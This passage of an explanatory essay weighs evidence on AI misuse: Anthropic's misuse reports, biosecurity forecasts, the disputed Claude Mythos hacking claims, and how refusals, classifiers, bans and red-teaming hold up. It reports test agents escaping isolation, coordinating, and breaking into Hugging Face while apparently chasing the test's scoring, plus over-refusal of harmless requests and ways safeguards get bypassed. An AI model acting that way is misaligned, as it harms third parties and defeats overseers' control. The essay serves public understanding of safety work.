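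None of the five cases involves a lone amateur with a grudge, the threat Amodei finds most frightening. They involve trained scientists, several of them in state-supported research. That may be because such amateurs are rare, or because Anthropic published the cases it considered most notable, which would exclude a clumsy request for a weapon. The company also can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers. Its report is good evidence that some misuse happens, but it can't show how common any kind of misuse is.

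The most serious harm in Anthropic's report may be surveillance rather than weapons. One subscriber, probably a consultant, used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards in Mali, and removed a control that would have required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but the system runs without Claude. Critics such as Bender, who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms already under way, could cite this case.

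### What forecasters expect

Because there are so few attacks to count, researchers have also asked experts for estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under various assumptions. The experts' median answers are below.

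| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI capabilities. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey then implied a yearly risk of 1.5%, five times the baseline.

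There are reasons not to take the experts' risk estimates literally. An AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus would be far more dangerous than one that scored high on a written exam, yet the median risk estimate for the first was slightly lower. Medians from small groups are noisy, and people find it hard to tell very small probabilities apart. The experts also expected AI to pass the test much later than it did, but that error does not show that they were right about what the progress would lead to.

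The last row of the table suggests that precautions could remove most of the added risk. The AI safeguards in that scenario include keeping the most capable models closed and making them harder to trick. But the 0.4% figure also reflects checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI safeguards.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, also asked the 77 people who had forecast Active Site's results to estimate this risk before and after the results came out. They also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, and included laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median first estimate was again 0.3%, even though models had by then matched the virologists on the test. The participants and the question were not quite the same, but this suggests that the test result alone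 had not persuaded people that the risk was five times as high.

Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing how few novices had succeeded, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with chatbots and 5% without them.

Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts varied widely around the first median. A quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed in the second round, after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so some of the new agreement may come from conformity.

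## Were the warnings about Claude Mythos and hacking hype?

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the best case so far for comparing a company's warning with what followed, because warnings about hacking are easier to check than warnings about biological weapons. The people who maintain a program can confirm that a flaw exists and count how many they fix, while very few people have ever attempted a biological attack.

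Much of the dispute depends on the difference between a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. An attacker needs both, and a model can be good at finding flaws without being good at building attacks.

### The claims of 7 April

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The company expected other developers to have similar models soon, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

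Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Nobody else could use the model or see most of the evidence. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so it would be irresponsible to describe them. They admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic hashes, which work like fingerprints, of the withheld documents. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can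 check that it matches the hash published in April, but until then the hash doesn't reveal what the document contains.

### What Schneier said

Six days later, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points uncritically. In the same post, he wrote that the new models build effective exploits without human involvement, and that those who were panicking were right about the problem, even if nobody could predict the timing. People who cite him as a sceptic often leave this out. He objected mainly to the idea that the problem was unique to Mythos.

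He was harsher by June, when he denied in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also wrote that there was "something fishy" about Anthropic's data, because developers had patched almost none of the flaws. These claims are more useful than his remark about PR because later evidence bears on them.

### Thousands of flaws from 198 reviews

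When Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found thousands of severe flaws, its contractors had manually reviewed only 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of those cases, and Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from that result. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* made the reliance on those 198 reviews its main criticism.

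The 198 flaws the contractors reviewed may not have resembled the rest, because Anthropic sent them the ones it considered most severe. A random sample of that size would have been large enough, with a margin of error of only about four or five percentage points either way.

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave a much larger count for the open-source programs that the company had scanned itself.

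| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported by the model, at any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people, out of those 6,202 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |

Ottenheimer, a security writer who has repeatedly criticised Anthropic, pointed out that the first two figures are the model's own ungraded output. That leaves 1,094 severe flaws that people had confirmed by late May. The model's ratings were often too high, since only 62% of the checked reports it had rated high or critical proved to be both real and that serious. If the unchecked reports held up at the same rate, the total would be nearly 3,900, so "thousands" was probably true. Anthropic also says that its partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in their own software, but outsiders cannot check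 most of that figure.

Nearly five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has reported. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. Of the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. Maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own work, but the gap is large and in the same direction as the one in May.

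Garrity also found that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than the 202 it listed as fixed, which made him doubt the company's claim that 91.4% of its checked findings were real. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of the ledger's 2,736 entries were still waiting for a fix. The withdrawn entries make up 9% of the total, about what would be expected if Anthropic's figure were right, though the share could rise as maintainers work through the rest. Garrity's complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger, because Anthropic's own dashboard counted 421 fixes, more than double the ledger's total, and he could not reconcile the two.

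Ordinary delays explain at least part of the shortage of patches that Schneier found fishy. In May, developers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws that Anthropic had reported. The company said that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun, and that some overworked volunteers had asked it to slow down. But Anthropic had already sent maintainers 1,129 unchecked reports in addition to the checked ones. About 90 days later, even the higher figure of 421 fixes left most of the reports unresolved. Probably many of the flaws were not worth a maintainer's time, and finding flaws with AI had also become much faster than fixing them. That difference in speed is worrying because an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

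### The missing false alarms

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie complained that Anthropic had shown "a highlight reel of spectacular successes" without revealing how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Ottenheimer similarly noted that Mythos's 244-page system card contained no false-positive rate and no count of newly discovered flaws.

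They were right that the false-alarm rate was missing in April. The May update partly supplied it. People checked 1,752 reports and found that 9.4% were false. That rate is low, but the reports had already passed a filter. Carlini and colleagues had a second copy of Mythos review each report and discard the unimportant ones before any person saw the rest. For many types of flaw, they could also run the program to see whether it crashed, which eliminates most mistakes. The false-alarm rate in the unfiltered output is still unknown.

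A company that uses Anthropic's filters may not care about the unfiltered rate. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, told Anthropic that Mythos raised fewer false alarms than human testers did. But Garrity reports that of the five vulnerabilities Mythos flagged in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

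### Attacks on a browser without its protections

In Anthropic's most striking comparison, Mythos turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits 181 times, while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. Marcus objected in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the test was much easier than a real attack because Anthropic had switched off the browser's sandbox, which stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

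The test used a simplified version of Firefox without its sandbox, as Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote. Mozilla had also already fixed the flaws, which Opus 4.6 had found. So the 181 exploits would not have let anyone take over an up-to-date computer, and news reports that implied otherwise were wrong. But Mythos and Opus 4.6 faced the same simplified browser, so the missing sandbox does not explain why Mythos succeeded so much more often.

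Anthropic also claimed that Mythos had written another browser exploit that did escape the sandbox. The company published only a fingerprint of the exploit, so readers in April could not check the claim.

In ExploitBench, one of the later, harder tests, models try to build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with its standard protections switched on. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a LessWrong essay by a professional security tester, Mythos reached the most serious level of attack on 16 to 18 of the flaws. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that sceptics most often compare with Mythos, did so on one or two. This result supports Anthropic's claim much better than the Firefox test does. However, the attacks stopped short of escaping the sandbox, and Anthropic supported the benchmark's development.

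Tom's Hardware also objected, incorrectly, that Mythos had been unable to exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux because of the system's layered defences. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos exploits that gave someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine complete control of it. One of them took under a day to develop and cost less than $2,000.

### Did small models find the same flaws?

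The sceptics' most popular evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code, and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised a serious flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model worked out the whole problem and another worked out most of it.

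Several well-known sceptics relied on this one test by AISLE, a company with a competing product. Schneier and Marcus both cited it. Newport cited it twice in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, apparently without realising, because he credited one mention to the head of Hugging Face, who was only quoting AISLE. According to the LessWrong essay, Schneier also advises AISLE.

The models in the experiment also had an easier task than Mythos. Fort showed each model the function that contained the flaw, and in the OpenBSD case the prompt hinted at the kind of mistake to look for. Mythos had started with a whole program and an instruction to find a vulnerability. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion of the test, compared Mythos's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the experiment's to telling a needle from a single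 straw.

That difference matters because the models can raise false alarms. After publishing, Fort gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, three times each. They had detected the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also flagged a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected code, and only one model was right every time.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, five of which contain serious flaws. A model that catches all five but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions produces nearly 6,700 reports, of which about one in 1,300 is real. If it wrongly flags only 1% of the sound functions, about one report in 21 is real, and a small team could check them all. The two-thirds figure is probably too high for ordinary code, because corrected functions look more like flawed ones than ordinary functions do. Even so, a model that recognizes every flaw it is pointed to can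 still be useless for searching a whole program.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran the harder version of the test. According to the LessWrong essay, it gave several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the files containing the two flaws and asked them to find vulnerabilities without hints. None found either flaw. They mostly failed even when Semgrep told them which function to look at.

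Fort had stated these limits clearly, including that his results were an upper bound on what the small models could do alone. He argued that a good system of tools around a cheap model can narrow the search and filter out false alarms. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw this way, but has not claimed the same for the OpenBSD one. His narrower argument, that Anthropic overstated how exclusive the ability to find flaws was, has held up better than the version his readers spread.

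### What maintainers found

Mozilla's experience is the strongest evidence of Mythos's ability. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

Curl's experience with Mythos is the best argument that the warnings were hype. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, expected a long list of vulnerabilities and got one minor one. He called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" and saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, which had already found a dozen or more in curl.

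Curl is small, does one kind of job, and is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, while a browser is huge and has to run code from strangers. After other tools had checked curl, there may have been little left to find. But Fort replied in the comments on the LessWrong essay that AISLE's system had found six more vulnerabilities in curl after Stenberg fixed the one Mythos found. Those six show that there were still vulnerabilities to find, but they don't prove that AISLE's system is better in general, since AISLE had been scanning curl since mid-2025 and had apparently missed them earlier too.

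Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most careful outside review. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted publicly recorded severe vulnerabilities at 21 large organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos may have caused the rise, but the organisations had also begun spending far more on finding vulnerabilities, partly with Anthropic's $100 million. Nobody has given an older model the same budget on the same software, so nobody knows how many of those flaws it would have found.

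Anthropic's own statements suggest that its older models were already good at finding security flaws. Newport points out that only months before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had used nearly the same words to announce that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6 found severe flaws almost everywhere they looked.

The evidence about building exploits is much clearer. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of which measure that skill, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Newport had called Mythos "solid incremental progress" because it scored 83.1% on one well-known test while Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Epoch regards that test as close to its ceiling, so even a much better model could not score much higher.

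### A simulated attack on a company

Breaking into an organisation takes more than finding a flaw and exploiting it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the simulation, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that simulation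 before, and Mythos had failed it in April.

AISI's first results came from an early version of Mythos and its later ones from the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received, so the model had not improved with practice. Each version had only ten attempts, which makes the rise from three successes to six weak evidence on its own that the later version was better. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large nearly one time in five. The industrial simulation and Epoch's index make a real improvement more likely.

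GPT-5.5 also captured the company network in three attempts out of ten. Sceptics noted that the public could already use that model and that no wave of catastrophic hacking had followed. This was a fair challenge to the idea that Mythos was uniquely capable. But GPT-5.5 was much weaker at building exploits, and its success on the network fits Anthropic's prediction that other developers would soon catch up.

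AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI's wider tests also showed rapid progress. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling about every 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend, though AISI could not tell whether a faster one had begun.

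### The release in June

On 9 June, two months after the warning, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than the model it had withheld. Marcus took the release as proof that the warning had been hype. He wrote that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and that a model once too dangerous for the public was suddenly available to anyone who could pay, yet the world had not ended.

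Anthropic had said from the start, on 7 April, that it eventually wanted customers to use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous answers. So releasing a model with safeguards did not contradict the warning. The calm of those two months is also weak evidence that the danger was invented, because Anthropic was then keeping the model from the people it was worried about.

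The timing of the release gives Marcus a better argument than the release itself. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released one 18 days later. Either its safeguards improved very quickly, or the May statement was too pessimistic. Anthropic had also originally held Mythos back to give defenders time to fix their software. In late May they had patched only about one in seven of the severe open-source flaws it had reported, so by June public safety depended more on the safeguards than on the patches.

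### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

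These were not Anthropic's models, so the incident cannot confirm anything about Mythos. It matters here because it involved a real company's computers rather than a simulation, and because the evidence did not begin with an AI developer's press release. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

One could see the incident mainly as a failure of containment. OpenAI had set agents to work on hacking without sealing them in, so on this view its engineers are to blame and the incident is weak evidence of how powerful the agents were.

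Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but they still needed some ability to break into another organisation. How much they needed depends on how well Hugging Face had protected the systems they reached, and nobody has put an older model in the same situation. The incident is therefore good evidence that current agents can break into a real organisation, but it reveals little about how much they have improved. Because no human attacker was involved, it also doesn't show how much such agents would help a criminal.

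### Which claims survived

Tests by outsiders have supported Anthropic's central claim that Mythos was far better than earlier models at turning flaws into working attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that this ability worried Anthropic's researchers most and was a main reason for restricting the model. AISLE's experiment, the sceptics' favourite, did not ask any model to build a working exploit. Anthropic had made it easy to confuse finding flaws with exploiting them by putting the thousands of discovered flaws at the top of its announcement.

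The severity ratings proved unreliable. The impression that AI had only just become able to find serious flaws, or that only Anthropic's model could, was also wrong. Marcus and Newport were right to say that hackers could not suddenly take down any system they liked, though Anthropic had not quite claimed they could. Newport called Mythos an incremental improvement, which now looks wrong about exploits but may still prove right about finding flaws.

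The most important unverified claim for the misuse debate is that Mythos helps non-experts. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. They did not say how many engineers had tried this or how many had ended up without an exploit. Engineers at an AI company are also not typical amateurs. Testing the claim would take a trial like Active Site's, with ordinary people trying to break into a defended practice network, some with the model and some without it.

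## Do safeguards on AI models stop misuse?

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 left the public heavily dependent on the model's safeguards. Critics doubt that safeguards are reliable enough for this. They say the testing is haphazard, a model often cannot distinguish a harmful request from an innocent one, and an attacker can always download a different model. Defenders reply that a safeguard can fail often and still be useful if getting past it takes attackers enough time.

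### How the layers work

The innermost layer is the model's own training. A model trained only on vast amounts of text will try to answer almost anything, so developers train it further to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers outside the model check the prompt before it reaches the model and the answer before it reaches the user.

Other layers apply to the customer rather than the message. A company can monitor each account's requests for suspicious patterns, then suspend or ban the account and, in serious cases, report the user to the police. Identity checks make it harder for a banned user to come back. With vetted access, the company checks who people are and what they work on before giving them abilities that it denies to everyone else, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview partners.

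Bans matter because attackers can otherwise keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that refusals and classifiers together let through one dangerous request in 1,000. A user who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the company bans the user after 20 tries, that chance falls to 2%. Real attackers would do better in both cases because they learn from their failures.

Stacking filters also helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Two filters that each miss one harmful request in ten would together miss only one in 100 if their mistakes were unrelated, but a request that gets past one filter may well get past the other.

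### What a red-team test can prove

Developers look for weaknesses in these layers by red-teaming. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater". They examined 104 research papers and six red-teaming exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and two versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what testers should look for, who should test, or what would count as success.

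Some red-teaming exercises investigated a particular danger, such as a threat to national security, while others asked people to find anything harmful. Testers recruited from the general public usually had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the kind of harm that was easiest to produce. Experts had more freedom, and two of the exercises ran for six or seven months. A model could therefore go through red-teaming without anyone seriously trying to get help with a weapon.

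All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, yet none led to a decision not to release the model. Releasing a model after finding a fault can be reasonable if the developer fixes the fault first, but outsiders often could not check whether this had happened. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and companies had no common standard for reporting whether their fixes worked. The finding dates from January 2024. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows that a developer's tests can now delay a public release.

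Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming has some use. In every exercise it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, and they accept that companies may do better work in private. They call it theater only when people offer it as the answer to every worry about AI. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify which flaws testers should be able to find or what should happen when they found them.

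Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, use the concept of securitization to explain why governments accepted such a vague promise. In security studies, the term refers to the routines that allow an organisation to make claims about what is safe that others accept. A company trains its model to refuse, asks testers to find the gaps, trains the model again on what they found, and presents this cycle as evidence of responsible development. Spelda and Stritecky argue that the cycle improves the product but cannot guarantee that it is safe.

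Their reasoning comes from ordinary software testing. A program with 30 yes-or-no branches can have more than a billion possible paths (2³⁰), and a chatbot can receive far more different inputs than that. Testers can try only a small sample, and they do not know whether the errors are spread evenly or clustered among the inputs they didn't try.

This is a sound argument that the cycle cannot guarantee protection, but it does not show that the cycle gives none, which is what Schneier's definition of theater requires. Spelda and Stritecky recommend more diverse testers and small models built for a single job, which are easier to test. These remedies are aimed mainly at fairness and accountability. A company that switches to a small model for matching applicants to vacancies reduces its own risks, but an attacker will still look for a general model.

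### Harmful requests that look innocent

Even thorough testing would leave a problem that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe in *AI safety is not a model property*, an early 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a request is often harmful because of something the model cannot see. A phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The attachment does the damage, and the model that wrote the email never sees it. To refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all. Feffer and colleagues list phishing material among the things a properly working model should never produce, which is hard to reconcile with this example.

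Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biology. Most questions an attacker would ask about laboratory work are ones any biologist might ask, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to ensure it never helped an attacker. They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user intends.

The argument works best against the goal of never helping an attacker, but a model that refuses only the most revealing questions still withholds some help. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that information on creating pathogens was readily available online. That now looks less reassuring, because Zhang's novices did badly on biology questions with only the internet.

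They concede that monitoring avoids part of the problem, because an analyst can study hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each one alone. Suppose, for example, that one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to ask each of a series of questions. After one such question, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is about two in a million. After 20, if each counts as independent evidence, it is about one in two, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. That would justify investigating the account, even though no single question would justify a refusal.

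The company can do this only if it knows that all the questions came from the same person, which is one reason for identity checks. Vetted access supplies the missing context more directly, because the company learns who is asking and why before the model answers.

### The cost to honest users

A company that cannot see the context of a request can block more misuse only by refusing more requests, and most of the people it refuses will be honest. Feffer and colleagues cite research in which safety training made models refuse to explain how to buy a can of Coke. Such mistakes are mostly an annoyance, but they are more serious for virologists and security researchers, whose ordinary work looks much like an attacker's.

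In the draft guide *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the internet-security engineer Rescorla (2026) writes that it is unclear how well safeguards can distinguish legitimate security research from an attack. Safeguards have the same difficulty in biology, as Anthropic found when its classifier blocked the grant application.

Even a low error rate would produce many wrong refusals. Rescorla cites a report that OpenAI was handling more than two billion queries a day in 2025. If a filter wrongly blocked one honest request in 1,000 (an invented rate), it would turn away two million of them a day. If attackers sent 1,000 dangerous requests a day and the filter caught them all, only about one block in 2,000 would be correct.

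The rate of wrong refusals can also be low on average but high for particular groups of users. Suppose one request in 500 concerned virology and all the wrong refusals fell on those requests. A filter with an overall error rate of 0.1% would then refuse half of all virology questions. Developers who want to show that their filters are tolerable should therefore publish separate rates for biologists and security researchers.

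Wrong refusals can weaken the other layers too. Rescorla points out that when a system refuses an innocent request, the user has a reason to rephrase it and try again. Honest people then behave a little like attackers, which makes monitoring harder. Vetted access would help scientists at well-known institutions, but independent researchers might struggle to qualify.

Researchers can also turn to open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

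### Models that anyone can download

Attackers can download open-weight models. Developers can train these models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily, and nobody can force them to run classifiers or let a company monitor their requests. Rescorla calls safeguards "modestly effective" on company-hosted models, but doubts they can stop sophisticated users, who will settle for a slightly weaker open model.

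Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate comes from an index that combines many tests of ability. The average gap on that index was eight points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking ability may be a little longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On the simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

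The gap may not be closing steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, a newer version, was six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so this does not show that the gap has widened again. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. If that were true of Epoch's general index, its four-month gap would actually be nearly eight months.

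A lag in months is also a poor guide to how soon open models will match a sudden jump. If AISI's figure held, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results could not be used to predict this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later tested Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but it helped build exploits without refusing.

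A weaker model may still appeal to attackers because it is cheap. AISI put the cost of a long run on its simulated networks at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2, and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. One Claude run costs as much as about 70 DeepSeek runs, although DeepSeek did not get as far. AISI's results cover only hacking, and it says they support no conclusions about other abilities, so they do not show how far open models lag in biology.

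### How much time a safeguard costs an attacker

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed defence of safeguards, describes how a hypothetical developer might show that its protections are good enough even though people will get past them. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's lead author works at Redwood Research, a research organisation, and several co-authors work at AISI.

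The threat model concerns a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts estimate how many such people try each year, how long they persist, how much harm a successful attempt would cause, and how likely they are to succeed without the AI assistant. Tests of the assistant without safeguards help the experts estimate how much it improves a novice's chances and how many dangerous requests a novice would make in a given time.

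The red team measures how long the safeguards delay a novice. Experts write a set of dangerous requests that represents the whole project, and the developer pays skilled testers to get the model to answer them. Each answer gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. The developer then plots the testers' progress against the time they spent. Testers keep their accounts even when they do something that would normally get them banned, because real bans would interrupt the test. Instead, the developer adds the delay a ban would have caused, which it estimates in a separate test.

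The central assumption is that safeguards delay a novice without otherwise changing what he can do:

*chance with safeguards after (w + e) months = chance without safeguards after w months*

Here *w* is the time he spends on useful work with the model, and *e* is the time he spends getting past the safeguards. The developer then calculates the added expected harm much as in the earlier formula, using a chance of success averaged over how long people persist.

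Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices try each year. Sixty give up after one month, 30 after three months and 10 after a year, which makes 270 months of effort in total. Each month of work raises a novice's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points without an AI assistant and by 0.5 with one that has no safeguards. The red team finds that every month of useful work requires two more months of getting past safeguards, so each month of total effort adds only a third as much to the chance of success.

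| Invented situation | Chance gained per month of effort | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1 points | 0.27 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.5 points | 1.35 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.17 points | 0.45 |

Without safeguards, the assistant adds 1.08 expected successes a year. The safeguards prevent 0.90 of these, or five-sixths, even though anyone can get past the safeguards with enough time. If each month of useful work required four extra months of getting around the safeguards, attackers would do no better with the assistant than without it.

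Measurements of the effort needed to bypass safeguards vary widely. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported evidence that classifiers make a hosted model's safeguards harder to bypass, as Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge. In mid-2026, safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of leading open-weight models. Most of the novices in Zhang's study, who used mid-2025 chatbots, also mentioned no difficulty getting dangerous information.

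### Where the safety case could fail

Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose cautious versions of them. For example, they assume that a fixed number of people attempt misuse each year, so the assistant's availability doesn't lead more people to try. They also treat attempts as independent, but one person could find a general way past the safeguards and publish it for others to use. In the invented example, expected successes would then rise back towards 1.35 a year.

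The proposed solution is to respond quickly. The developer keeps testing after release, pays people who report weaknesses, and looks for bypasses that others are selling. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the acceptable limit, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In one simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after the safeguards failed completely, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. In the invented example, a month without working safeguards would add at most 0.075 expected successes, compared with 0.90 for a year.

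The simulation's numbers were also only examples. Clymer and colleagues say their method does not suit attacks that take only a few days or a handful of requests, because a developer could not react in time. It probably suits biological attacks better than some kinds of hacking.

The safety case also covers only novices, whereas Anthropic's published biology cases involved trained scientists, who may need fewer answers and can judge them better. Several important steps, including the claim that the test requests are representative, have no support except "expert assessment", so someone who distrusts the experts has little reason to accept the conclusion.

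Even so, a developer that followed this method would address much of Feffer's criticism. It would have to name the attacker it had in mind, set a risk limit before testing, and refuse to release a model that exceeded it. Critics could then dispute particular numbers instead of whether the testing was meaningful.

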